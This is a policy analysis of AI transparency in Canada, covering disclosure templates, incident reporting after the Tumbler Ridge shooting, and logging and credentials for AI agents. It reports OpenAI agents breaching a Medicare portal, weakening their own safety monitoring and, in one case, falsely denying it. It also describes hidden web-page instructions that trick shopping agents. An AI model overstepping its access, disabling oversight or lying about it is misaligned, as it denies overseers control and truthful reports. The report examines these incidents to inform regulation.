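The practical objection is strong, but the comparison with search engines is weaker. A search engine links to a page where readers can see who wrote it and when, while a chatbot can mix up two people with the same name and present the result without a source.

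A published summary of the training data would not have solved OpenAI's problem, because most of the people affected would never have read it. But Castro reports that the commissioner was less concerned about people's expectations once ChatGPT had made them more aware of AI, so in later cases a company might argue that its summary had told everyone what to expect. Parliament could rule out that argument by stating that a summary does not count as consent.

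### Whether disclosure achieves its aims

Shen and colleagues argue that training data laws can fail in three ways. They may require the wrong information, the government may not enforce them, or the information may change nothing.

AB 2013 requires developers to publish the wrong information for creators. Training data disclosure laws are also poorly suited to detecting bias. To check whether training data represent the population, an auditor would need a large random sample or all of the data, but the laws mostly require descriptions. Even representative data would not guarantee fair results, and a developer can sometimes correct for unrepresentative data during training, so it would make more sense to test the finished system for bias.

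AB 2013 does not make any agency responsible for enforcing it. A violation can cost a company up to $2,500, a tiny fraction of the maximum fine under the EU's AI Act. Shen and colleagues compare AI disclosure with American food labels. In 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of the products it sampled misstated their vitamin A and C content. Between 1998 and 2008, it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

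Food labels also show how a disclosure rule can go wrong. After a new law required companies to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because declaring too much was less risky for companies than declaring too little. An AI company could say that its data "may include" every kind of copyrighted and personal material. If every developer did the same, consumers who objected might have no alternative.

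This argument is persuasive for training data but less so for information about what a system can do. A researcher can ask a chatbot for 500 court cases and count how many exist, but nobody outside the company can count the novels in its training data. A false claim about a chatbot's accuracy is therefore much easier to expose than one about its data, and a regulator with a small budget could reasonably start there.

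Shen and colleagues also do not measure what the laws in California and the EU have changed so far. Their prediction that disclosure will have little effect may prove too pessimistic if journalists and researchers use the information, as Shen and colleagues recommend. Encouragingly, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 of the transparency index's indicators in 2024, after the index's researchers asked them for reports. But AI21 Labs later stopped reporting its energy use, as a company easily can when no law requires it to continue.

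### What California and the EU require

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a transparency report on each model's intended uses, the types of output it can produce and any restrictions on its use. Large developers must add a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and reduce such risks, protect their systems from attack, and make sure their staff follow the framework. The law also requires incident reports.

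The EU's AI Act focuses more on the companies that build on a model. It requires developers of general-purpose models to give these companies information about the model's capabilities and limitations. Developers must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data.

A frontier framework is useful to a government or a safety researcher, and the EU's technical information is useful to a software company, but neither is much help to a tenant with a question about rent. Canada has only its voluntary code, under which developers should publish information on their systems' capabilities and limitations.

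Canada could accept the documents that developers already write for other governments. Anthropic, for example, uses a single compliance framework for California's law and the EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI. Canada would then need to ask only for what those documents lack, mainly a short summary for the public.

### An illustrative one-page template

The following example is for an imaginary public chatbot. ISED has not proposed a template, and all the entries are invented.

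| Heading | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Product | General-purpose chatbot, version 3. We last updated this page on December 1, 2026. |
| Good for | Drafting letters, summarising documents you provide, explaining general topics |
| Check before relying on it | Court cases, legal deadlines, doses of medicine |
| Where answers come from | Patterns in training data up to June 2026. It searches the web only if you turn search on. |
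| How often it is wrong | 12 of 100 factual questions, in an outside laboratory's test in October 2026 |
| Your conversations | We train on them unless you turn this off in the settings. |
| Training data | Public web pages, licensed news archives, books and AI-generated text. Creators can search for their work here. |
| Problems | Report an error or ask for a correction here. |
| Technical details | Read the full system card here. |

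The error rate would be the easiest entry to manipulate, since a company could choose simple test questions. A standards body could set the test instead, with separate versions for subjects such as law and health. ISED notes that some people favour standard templates because they make systems easier to compare, while others warn that a rigid format would not suit every kind of system. The template for a hiring tool, for instance, would need a row on the factors the tool uses to rank applicants.

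The developer could fill in most of the page and send it to the businesses that use its model. A bakery with a ready-made chatbot would add its own name, what the chatbot can help with and whom to contact about a problem.

Geist would probably add a link to the company's safety policies, including when it contacts the police, and another to its yearly report on government demands. The training data row would have to include a way for creators to request the removal of their work as well as search for it.

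OpenMedia would want the page to help people act on what they read. The row on problems could include ways to reach a person, refuse the use of AI or appeal a decision. An outside auditor would check the claims. OpenMedia would want the most harmful systems banned, however well they are documented.

The Canadian Bar Association's proportionate approach would limit the page to products that affect people's rights or their ability to trust what they see. A chatbot that gives legal or medical information would need a page, but a spell checker would not. The page might also be shorter. The training data row would be the most likely to be dropped, because it matters a great deal to songwriters but very little to most chatbot users.

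## Which AI incidents should be reported, and to whom

Model cards and system cards mostly describe a system before the public has used it much. Governments and researchers also want to know what goes wrong afterwards. According to ISED, they have limited information about serious incidents, because AI companies may document failures internally and decide what to make public.

Most of the Canadian debate about reporting AI incidents has centred on the shooting in Tumbler Ridge. People have cited it to argue that AI companies should have to publish their rules for contacting the police, or that they should have to report dangerous users. Incident reporting differs from both, because the company tells a regulator or the public about a failure of its own system.

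### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge attacker

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, told Solomon in a letter that human reviewers considered whether to refer the attacker's ChatGPT account to the police when the company banned it in June 2025. About a dozen employees discussed alerting the police before management decided against it, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. The attacker also had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became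 public.

Solomon and three other ministers met OpenAI on February 24. Two days later, the company promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police and to get better at detecting banned users who return. O'Leary also wrote that the company had made its referral criteria more flexible, because a person planning violence may not tell a chatbot the target, means and timing. Under the new criteria, it would have referred the account.

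In March, Solomon asked OpenAI to review every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the RCMP, the federal police (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in April (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). The government introduced Bill C-34 in June. On September 29, Carney said Parliament would address AI safety that fall, but it was unclear whether he meant C-34 or a separate bill (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*).

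It is uncertain whether a call to the police in 2025 would have prevented the attack. The RCMP is still investigating, and British Columbia's chief coroner has ordered an inquest that will examine AI's role, according to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026).

ChatGPT's part in the events is also in dispute. In September, the American magazine Mother Jones reported that the chatbot had given the attacker tactical advice. The magazine did not disclose its sources, and OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment, according to The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026). The New York Times (2026) reported that victims' families filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in April and survivors filed 30 more around the beginning of September. The British Columbia government is also suing the company.

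On December 3, a US judge rejected OpenAI's request to keep the conversations sealed. She ordered their release on December 8, except for those about weapons and explosives. The released conversations should show much of what ChatGPT wrote, though probably not how far it influenced the attacker.

### Publishing the rules for calling the police

Geist's proposed Act would make companies publish these rules. He told the House of Commons industry committee that a lack of transparency about AI systems had reduced public trust, and gave Tumbler Ridge as an example.

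OpenAI's letter strengthens his case. The company wrote in February that it had begun refining its criteria with outside experts several months earlier. If OpenAI had published dated versions of its policy, the public would have seen the change when the company made it.

But a published rule may reveal little about how staff apply it. Reasonable people can disagree about what is "credible" or "imminent", and the reported discussion among OpenAI's employees suggests that this account was not an easy case. Companies could make their rules more informative by adding anonymised examples of accounts that staff referred and accounts they did not, along with the total numbers reviewed and referred.

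Bill C-34 would partly do this. According to Voice Online, chatbot services would have to be transparent about their reporting thresholds in a crisis, such as when a user intends to harm somebody. The law firm BLG (2026) also lists "law-enforcement notification processes" among the subjects that companies would have to document. Geist could therefore get part of his AI Transparency Act through online safety law, although he had argued against extending that law to chatbots.

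### Reporting users to the police

Canada's private-sector privacy law allows a company to share personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. The dispute is about when a company must do so. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, wants Parliament to set a minimum threshold for reporting. The family of one injured child argues in its lawsuit that OpenAI already had a duty to report clear and imminent risks.

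In the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms' report on AI and surveillance, Hannaford (2026) argues against compulsory reporting on privacy grounds. People use chatbots to test ideas and explore doubts in private, and he expects them to censor themselves if the police might learn what they typed. He would require a warrant for all state access to personal data and limit that access to serious, imminent and credible threats.

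The number of users makes his concern more serious. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in February 2026. If a screening system wrongly flagged one user in 100,000 each week, it would flag 9,000 harmless people. Even if human reviewers cleared 95% of them, the company would still report 450 to the police every week. Some would be novelists or students. Others would be in distress, and an unexpected visit from armed officers could make things worse.

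A warrant requirement doesn't fully address the Tumbler Ridge case, because OpenAI's staff had already reviewed the account and the police would not have needed to search for anything. The company only had to decide whether to pass on what it knew. Parliament could limit a reporting duty to threats that employees have seen, without requiring companies to monitor more conversations. But a company could then avoid the duty by having employees look at fewer conversations.

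A company that could be fined for missing an attacker, but not for reporting an innocent person, would have good reason to report too many people.

The Government of Canada says that under C-34, the Digital Safety Commission would issue guidelines on when services should notify the RCMP about content that may signal a deadly or seriously harmful act. The Commission could revise these guidelines as it learned how many notifications had been useful, so they would be more flexible than a threshold in the statute.

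The bill would also create crisis intervention protocols for cases of self-harm, suicide or violence. The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’ but safety advocates say more work* (2026) quoted Wyatt Tessari L’Allié, the founder of AIGS Canada, who welcomed the bill but said its effectiveness would depend on the details. A protocol that directs a distressed user to a local helpline would intrude on privacy much less than a call to the police, but it might do little to stop someone who had already decided to attack.

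The case for publishing the rules is stronger than the case for compulsory reporting, because publishing them exposes nobody's conversations. Better evidence could change that judgement. If OpenAI published the results of the review that Solomon requested, Canadians could see how many more people the company would report to the police under the new criteria. The RCMP could then publish how many of those reports turned out to be serious.

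### How serious an incident has to be

A duty to report incidents would cover ChatGPT's behaviour, regardless of what the police knew about its user. If a chatbot gave tactical advice to someone planning an attack, the company would have to explain why its safeguards had failed and what it had changed.

ISED asked how to define a serious incident. It warned that a vague definition could lead to over-reporting and put an unreasonable burden on companies. The table applies two possible thresholds to cases from earlier sections and to a software flaw that ISED used as a case study.

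| Event | Harm | Death or serious injury only | Also near misses and large financial losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's conversations with the Tumbler Ridge attacker | Eight people killed; ChatGPT's role is in dispute | Report, if a possible contribution is enough | Report, on the same condition |
| Investment scam with a fake Elon Musk video | The Lloyds lost $177,023 | No report | Report, if the developer learns of it |
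| "Quinn", the car dealership's chatbot | A disagreement over about $7,000 | No report | Probably no report |
| Invented court cases | Wasted time and legal costs, usually modest in each case | No report | No report for a single case |
| Security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot | None described | No report | Report |

Tumbler Ridge shows why a reporting rule's standard for linking an AI system to a harm matters as much as its threshold for severity. If companies had to report only harm that their systems had caused, OpenAI could wait for the courts to decide whether its system had caused the harm, which may take years. A "reasonable likelihood" that the system contributed would be a better test for an early report, and the company could dispute the link in that report.

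A single court case invented by AI rarely does serious damage, but there are too many for a regulator to read a separate report on each. A yearly total for each product would show the pattern and take much less work to review.

Companies can learn from near misses before anyone gets hurt, but near misses are hard to define, since almost any wrong answer could have harmed somebody in some circumstances. A workable limit would be the test in the 2023 amendments to AIDA, which was whether only luck or outside intervention had prevented serious harm. That would include a chatbot recommending a lethal dose of medicine if a pharmacist happened to notice, but not a wrong answer about opening hours.

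### Who should report, and how quickly

ISED points out that the people operating a system are often the first to see an incident, while its developer may be better able to find the cause and correct it for every customer. For example, if a clinic's transcription software changes "15 milligrams" to "50", a nurse might notice the error, but only the software company can check whether it has happened at other clinics.

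A small deployer, such as a clinic, could send a short description of an incident to both the regulator and the company that makes the AI product, and the company would then have to investigate. This would suit small deployers because they can describe what happened without understanding the model. If the clinic told only the company, the regulator would depend on the company to report problems with its own product.

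A single reporting deadline would work badly because the most urgent facts and the most reliable ones become available at different times. A company could give a brief warning within a day or two if people were still in danger, and a full account some weeks later. The first notice would often contain mistakes, so the law should let companies correct it without penalty.

Some reports also need to stay confidential for a while. In January 2025, security researchers found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, that could have exposed an organisation's internal documents. They told Microsoft privately, and the public learned of the flaw in June, after the company had fixed it. Announcing the flaw in January could have helped attackers while customers were still vulnerable.

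This justifies delaying publication, but not permanent secrecy. Microsoft could have told a regulator in January, provided the regulator could protect the information. The law could then require publication once a fix was available or after a set number of months, whichever came first, and make companies ask the regulator for any extension. Trade secrets could stay out of the public version.

### Whether aviation's model would work for AI

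Liability is the hardest part of designing a reporting system, because a report creates a record that regulators and plaintiffs may later use. A company that fears a lawsuit therefore has a strong incentive not to report. OpenAI fought to keep its conversations with the attacker sealed, and a court ordered their release only because survivors, families and a province had sued.

ISED suggests aviation as an alternative model. It describes a voluntary, confidential reporting system that protects participants from most liability. In return, the industry gets shared data that help it prevent accidents. The United States' Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, shows how this can work.

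If a pilot misreads an instruction and climbs to the wrong altitude, but nobody gets hurt, she can report the error to NASA, which runs the reporting system and has no power to punish her. NASA's analysts remove details that could identify her, look for similar reports and warn the industry about hazards. If the aviation regulator later learns of the error from another source, it will generally not fine her or suspend her licence, provided she reported it within ten days.

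The protection doesn't apply to accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, and it doesn't prevent an injured person from suing. Separate rules require airlines and pilots to report accidents to the authorities.

Several of the conditions that make this system work are weaker in AI:

- There are many thousands of pilots, so it is fairly easy to hide the identity of one. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, and a competitor could probably guess which of them had written a detailed report.
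- A pilot values protection from the aviation regulator because it can take away her licence. Canada has no general AI regulator, so a promise not to punish companies would be worth much less to them. They have more to fear from lawsuits and bad publicity.
- A pilot is on the plane and has an obvious interest in its safety. An AI company may suffer commercially from an incident, but the worst harm usually falls on other people.

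NASA's role would also be hard to fill. The Canadian AI Safety Institute is a plausible recipient of reports because it does research and cannot fine companies. But it is part of ISED, so critics could raise the same conflict-of-interest objection they raised about AIDA.

The model fits individual employees better than companies. An engineer who sees a near miss could report it confidentially, even if her managers didn't want it reported. The law would have to protect her from dismissal, but a small team might still work out who wrote the report.

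A voluntary, no-fault system could be useful for near misses, since there is usually no victim who needs compensation. For deaths and other serious harm, reporting would have to be compulsory. Parliament could bar plaintiffs from using the incident report as evidence while still letting them obtain the underlying records. Companies could then write more candidly, and a victim's family could still ask a court for the chatbot's conversations.

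### OpenAI's reports on its own agents

By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had voluntarily published 19 cases in which its AI agents misbehaved, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most of the cases dated from May or June, so the public often learned about them months later.

An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and nobody told the government until September. Australia's prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). Late reporting can matter even if the damage is small, because the operator of a breached portal needs to check quickly what the intruder saw and close the gap.

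On October 20, OpenAI described two more recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied it. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Outsiders could hardly have discovered these events from news reports or by testing the product, so the company's willingness to publish them is valuable.

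The disclosures are evidence that a company will sometimes publish embarrassing information voluntarily. They are much weaker evidence that it will do so promptly, or that the 19 cases were the only ones. Voluntary reporting can also penalise the more open company, because one that publishes 19 incidents looks more dangerous than a competitor that publishes none. Requiring every developer to report on the same terms would make the comparison fairer.

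### Incident reporting in the EU and California

The EU and California both require some AI companies to report incidents, but their laws cover different events. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act is mainly about catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. The EU's AI Act also covers ordinary products in sensitive areas, such as hiring software.

| Law | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline |
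|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights law | National market surveillance authority | At most 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread violation |
| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days |
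| California, frontier models | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception by a model against its developer | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run a copy of the model without the developer's safeguards.

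The Tumbler Ridge attack would probably not count as a reportable incident under California's law. The law limits "catastrophic risk" to certain kinds of events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The attacker killed eight people and injured 27. The attack also did not involve theft of the AI model or loss of control over it.

The EU's definition is a better fit because it includes incidents that lead to a death "directly or indirectly". A company would still have to decide whether its chatbot's answers had contributed to the death. Providers of high-risk systems must report once they have established a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one.

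California probably would not require a report on the Australian breach either, since it apparently caused no death or injury. The October cases about safety monitoring come closer to requiring one. California requires a report when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI would be the first to judge whether the last condition was met, and it might have good reason to decide that it was not.

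It is too early to know whether either law improves safety. Because of the EU's postponement, the reports on high-risk systems, which concern most ordinary businesses, are still a year away. California's Office of Emergency Services is due to publish its first yearly summary in 2027, with the companies' identities removed. Because there are so few frontier developers, the office may have to leave out some of the most useful details to keep the companies anonymous.

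Canada could accept copies of reports that companies have already sent to California or the EU, which would add very little work. But if it relied entirely on California's definition of an incident, it would miss most of the incidents Canadians have experienced so far.

### Public databases of AI incidents

Until companies have to report AI incidents, researchers depend largely on public trackers. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs one such tracker, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. It uses large language models to find and classify news articles about AI-related events and to group those about the same event.

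Anyone can submit an incident to the AI Incident Database under standard guidelines, and an editor decides whether to include it. ISED considers this information higher in quality but more limited in scope than information collected automatically.

The AI Incident Database entry on Tumbler Ridge includes articles from Global News, Reuters and the French newspaper Le Parisien, as well as OpenAI's letter to Solomon. Researchers can use it to see what became public, but nobody could have compiled it in June 2025, when OpenAI banned the account. For the same reason, a tracker based on news reports would have missed the Australian breach for months.

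News coverage also distorts the totals. A strange or deadly event involving a famous company may get hundreds of articles, while a hiring tool that wrongly rejects 1,000 people may get none because the applicants never find out. Automated classification can add errors, such as counting two accounts of one event as two incidents.

A rising total can therefore mean that AI is doing more harm, that more people use it, or that journalists have become more interested. ISED states that AI incidents are increasing, which is quite likely given how quickly use has grown. To tell whether the *risk* is increasing, researchers would also need to know how often people use each kind of system. Companies have that information, and a useful incident report would include it.

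### What Canadian rules already cover

Some AI incidents already fall under Canadian reporting rules for particular sectors. If an AI-powered toy injures a child, the manufacturer has to tell Health Canada within two days and provide a fuller report within ten. The rule also covers near misses that could reasonably have caused a death or serious injury.

Makers of medical devices have similar duties, which would apply to diagnostic software that counts as a device. Reporting rules also cover accidents and incidents involving aircraft, ships, trains and pipelines. A railway would have to report a derailment whether or not an AI system contributed to it.

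These regulators know their industries, and a separate AI agency could duplicate their work. But a report on a faulty device may not mention AI, or may not identify the model behind it. Health Canada could then receive a report about a medical device, and a transport regulator could receive one about a train, without either knowing that the same model was involved. Adding a question about AI to the existing forms would be an easy way to find such connections.

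Existing privacy law also covers some incidents. A business must tell the Privacy Commissioner and the people affected about a security breach that creates a real risk of significant harm. If attackers had used the Copilot flaw to steal a company's customer files, the company would probably have had to report the theft. A company would not normally have to report a flaw that nobody had exploited.

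Bill C-8 covers cyber security incidents at designated companies in federally regulated sectors such as telecommunications, banking and energy. As introduced, it would give them no more than 72 hours to report an incident to the Communications Security Establishment, the federal cyber security and intelligence agency. They would then have to notify their own regulator. According to ISED, the reporting requirement would include incidents caused by AI.

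The duty to report an incident under C-8 depends on whose systems are affected. If an AI agent broke into a Canadian bank's critical systems, the bank would have to report the incident once it knew about it. The agent's developer would have no duty to report it under the bill unless it was also a designated operator, even if it had noticed the intrusion first. The bill would not apply to a chatbot that encouraged a user to commit violence, because nobody's computer systems would be at risk.

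For systems like these, Canada has only its voluntary code, which recommends that developers keep a database of reported incidents. Signatories do not have to show the database to anyone. A narrow federal rule could fill much of this gap by requiring developers of general-purpose systems to report serious harm and to warn the operator of any outside system when their agents breach it.

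## How the actions of AI agents could be recorded and traced

A developer can report what its AI agent did only if there is a record of it. An agent may take dozens of steps to finish one task, using websites and software from several companies, and its user often sees only the result. ISED asked what companies should record about their agents and to whom they should disclose it. The law firm Miller Thomson (2026) expects that as agents do more for people, it will become more important to have reliable records of what an agent did, when it did it and under what authority.

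### How an agent works

Most agents are built around a language model, which cannot buy anything by itself because it only produces text. The software around the model gives it the user's instruction and a list of tools, such as a calendar, a web browser or a shop's checkout. The model replies with a request to use one of them, for example to search a shop for paper towels. The software carries out the request and returns the result to the model. The model then chooses the next step, and this repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or the software stops it.

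Every request passes through this software, so it is the obvious place to record them. It can also enforce limits. If the user sets a limit of $50 per order, the software can block a $300 order whatever the model writes.

Two open standards have made agents easier to connect. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, connects an agent to other agents, including those of other companies. A shopping agent might use MCP to read a household's grocery list and A2A to ask a shop's sales agent for a discount. Both protocols set a format for messages, but this does not oblige anyone to keep them.

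*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Twenty supported MCP, but only six, all of them platforms for businesses, supported A2A.

The number of organisations that use agents is harder to establish. Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies from mid-2025, in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with them. An experiment could be a single team's trial, and the share of companies that have let an agent spend money unsupervised may be much smaller. Statistics Canada's 2026 survey counted virtual agents together with chatbots, so it does not show how many Canadian organisations use agents.

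### Twelve packages instead of one package of twelve

In ISED's case study, a consumer tells an agent to buy a household item once a month without asking her to confirm each order. The agent misinterprets the instruction and orders twelve packages instead of one package of twelve. ISED says it is not straightforward to decide whether the consumer, the business operating the agent or the agent's original developer is responsible.

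Suppose the item is paper towels, and the shop sells a pack of 12 rolls for $24.99. The agent finds the right pack and sends a request to add it to the cart with a quantity of 12. The shop charges $299.88, and the customer learns of the mistake when 144 rolls arrive. Six records would help explain what happened.

| Record | What it could show | Who probably has it | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
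| Instruction | Whether she asked for "a 12-pack" or "12 packs" | The customer and the company running the agent | Whether her wording caused the mistake |
| Permissions | Any spending limit, and whether the agent could buy without asking | The company running the agent | Whether the agent exceeded its authority |
| Model version | Which model chose the quantity, and whether it had just changed | The company running the agent and the model's developer | Whether the developer may have caused the fault |
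| Tool call | The product and quantity the agent requested | The company running the agent; the shop has the order it received | Whether the mistake happened before the order reached the shop |
| Confirmation | Whether anyone saw and approved the total | The company running the agent | Whether the customer had a fair chance to stop the order |
| Merchant's response | The product listing, the cart total and the receipt | The shop, and possibly the company running the agent | Whether the shop misled the agent or processed the order wrongly |

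Comparing these records would show where the number went wrong. If the listing clearly offered 12 rolls and the tool call had a quantity of 12, the model probably misread the instruction. If the call had a quantity of one and the receipt had 12, the fault was probably in the shop's system. If the listing left out the pack size, a human shopper could have made the same mistake.

A copy of the listing could also reveal an attack. If the log contained only the purchase, a successful attack would look like an ordinary mistake by the model. ISED warns that criminals can trick shopping agents into buying overpriced or unwanted goods, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page. Staufer and colleagues found documented weaknesses of this kind in two of the five browser agents they studied.

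The confirmation record would be empty because the customer had turned confirmations off. Products differ in how much they let an agent do alone. According to Staufer and colleagues, ChatGPT Agent asked for approval before checkout, while Perplexity's Comet, an AI browser, carried on once the user had started it. An approval is better evidence if the company also records what the customer saw. A prompt that read "Buy 12 packs for $299.88?" would have given her a real chance to notice the mistake, unlike one that read only "Continue?"

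The customer has the weakest position in any dispute, since she may have only her instruction to the agent, the receipt and the delivered goods. A log would do little for her unless she could get a copy.

### Activity logs

An activity log is a timed list of the operations an agent's software carried out. The main effort to standardise these logs comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software. OpenTelemetry records each operation as a "span", which has a start time, an end time and details such as the name of the tool. All the spans in one task share a number that links them.

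OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines such a span as a call to a model that produces either a response or a request to use a tool. In the paper towel case, one span would cover the model's choice of quantity, and another would cover the tool that filled the cart. An investigator could then follow the order step by step if the company had also recorded the quantity.

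The standard is usable but unfinished. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* still has the status "Development". It says that existing monitoring software using version 1.36 or earlier should not switch to a newer version by default. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in each of the next five versions, including a new name for the field that identifies the model's supplier. An auditor who searched two companies' logs for the same field could therefore miss one company's records if the companies used different versions.

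The project moved these conventions to a separate repository in June so that they could develop at their own pace. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that they had no official release as of August 21. ISED notes that Anthropic already lets organisations monitor Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, through OpenTelemetry, and that a growing number of firms sell monitoring software for agents.

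A detailed log can be more intrusive than a chat history. To schedule one appointment, an agent might read a month of email and a calendar that lists visits to a clinic. If the log includes everything the agent read, the company running the agent will have a copy that hackers could steal or the police could demand. The company could instead record only tool names, times and quantities. That log would show that the agent ordered 12 packs, but it would omit the customer's exact wording, which the dispute may depend on.

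Even a complete log will not show for certain why the model chose 12. Developers can store the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but this text may leave out what determined the choice. Asking the agent afterwards is even less reliable. One of OpenAI's agents, for example, falsely denied weakening the company's monitoring.

The log also usually belongs to a company that may be at fault, and that company could delete or alter an embarrassing entry. Sending the customer a short record of the instruction, the quantity and the total at the time of the order would make later changes much easier to detect.

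### Credentials that a website can verify

The shop may not know that its customer is software. Browsers and other programs normally identify themselves to websites with a line of text called a user-agent string. Anyone can copy this text, so a website cannot rely on it. A developer can also publish the internet addresses its agents use. These are harder to fake, but they don't help if the agent runs on the user's own computer.

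A digital signature, which C2PA also uses for pictures, is stronger. The developer's software signs each request with a secret key, and the website uses a matching public key to check who sent the request and that nobody altered its signed parts on the way.

The signing standard already exists, but at the end of 2025 only one of the 30 agents in the index, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests. Seven published stable user-agent strings and IP addresses. Six used strings like those of the Chrome browser and ordinary home or local IP addresses, which made them look like human visitors. ISED still considered work on agent credentials immature in July 2026.

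Some developers have a commercial reason not to identify their agents, because a website can block an agent it recognises. Amazon threatened Perplexity with legal action because Perplexity's agent, Comet, did not identify itself. Perplexity has argued that an AI assistant fetching content for a user works "just like a human assistant". The comparison is somewhat persuasive when a person has asked for one product page, but less so for buying, because an agent can place orders much faster than a person can notice a mistake.

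Requiring agents to identify themselves could still hurt consumers. A shop could refuse agents that compare its prices with a competitor's, or charge those agents' users more. Such a requirement would work better with some limit on how shops could use the information.

How much privacy customers lose depends on what the credential identifies. A signature that identifies only the AI product reveals no more about the customer than the shop would learn anyway. If every agent carried a permanent number for its user, shops could combine their records and track her across the web.

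In the paper towel case, a valid signature would help rule out a thief with the customer's password. It would not show whether she wanted 12 packs or had authorised the agent to spend $299.88. The shop would need separate proof of her permission, such as a signed spending limit attached to the order.

### A chain of custody between agents

Tracing becomes much harder when agents pass work to each other. A customer might tell a general assistant to restock the house. The assistant asks a shopping agent from another company to find paper towels, and the shopping agent places an order with the shop's own sales agent. Each company may have a complete log of its part, but nobody can reconstruct the whole purchase without matching all three logs.

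A chain of custody would connect the agents' records. Every message in a transaction would carry the same transaction number, and each agent would sign what it passed on and keep a copy of what it received. If the customer's assistant received "one pack of 12" and sent "12 packs", the records would show that the assistant had made the mistake. The shopping agent's developer could then show that its agent had followed the request it received.

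ISED lists transparency about this chain among the possible measures. It is the least developed of the three in practice. According to Greptime's version history, OpenTelemetry's version 1.41 distinguishes calls to an agent running elsewhere from calls to one inside the same program. This is a useful start, but a common log format does not ensure that the next company keeps its records or shares them. An agent will also be missing from the chain if its owner downloaded it, changed it and turned off logging, which is easy with open-source agents such as OpenClaw.

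The full chain could also reveal too much. If the customer told her assistant to pay up to $40 and the shop's sales agent could read that instruction, the agent would have little reason to offer the pack for $24.99. Each company should therefore see only the messages it needs to do its part, and the companies should combine their records only if there is a dispute.

Responsibility for some failures would remain hard to assign even with a complete chain. ISED points out that agents can miscoordinate because they have both shared and individual goals. For example, two people in one household might each have an agent that orders a pack when it notices the last roll. Both agents would have followed their instructions, so the records would show two correct orders.

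### What agent developers disclose

The index is the best available evidence on what developers publish about their agents. Staufer and colleagues used language models to find 95 candidates, then selected 30 that could act with limited supervision, suited general tasks and had a substantial public, market or industry presence. They looked for 45 facts about each agent, and a second researcher checked every entry. Companies had four weeks to correct the results, but only 23% responded, and they made substantive comments on only four agents.

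No public information was found for 227 of the 1,350 entries (17%), including 135 of the 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact (56%). Only four agents had their own system cards. The rest had at most documents about the underlying model, from which a buyer cannot learn how the finished agent handles payments or what it does when a tool fails.

Ten of the 30 agents gave users detailed traces of their actions, and six summarized their reasoning without detailing each tool call. Twelve provided no usage monitoring, or only a notice that the user had reached a limit. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop them, but four did not, although they could act without supervision. For 21 agents, the researchers found no documented practice of telling users or other people by default that they were dealing with AI.

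The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), also found ample information about what agents could do and much less about safety. The two editions used different selection criteria, so they are poor evidence of a trend.

An agent may have a feature even if its entry is missing from the index. The researchers read documents and tried some demonstrations, but did not test how the agents behaved. A bank may also receive logs and security reports that the supplier does not publish. The information is almost a year old, and these products change every few months. The index is strong evidence that outsiders could learn little about the safety of these agents, but weaker evidence of how safe they were.

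ISED asked whether businesses have the information they need to use agents confidently. At the end of 2025, a small business that relied on public documents mostly lacked this information. Independent verification may help. ISED reports that some firms now test agents against published security and risk standards before a company deploys them, then continue to monitor them.

### Who would pay for the extra packages in Canada

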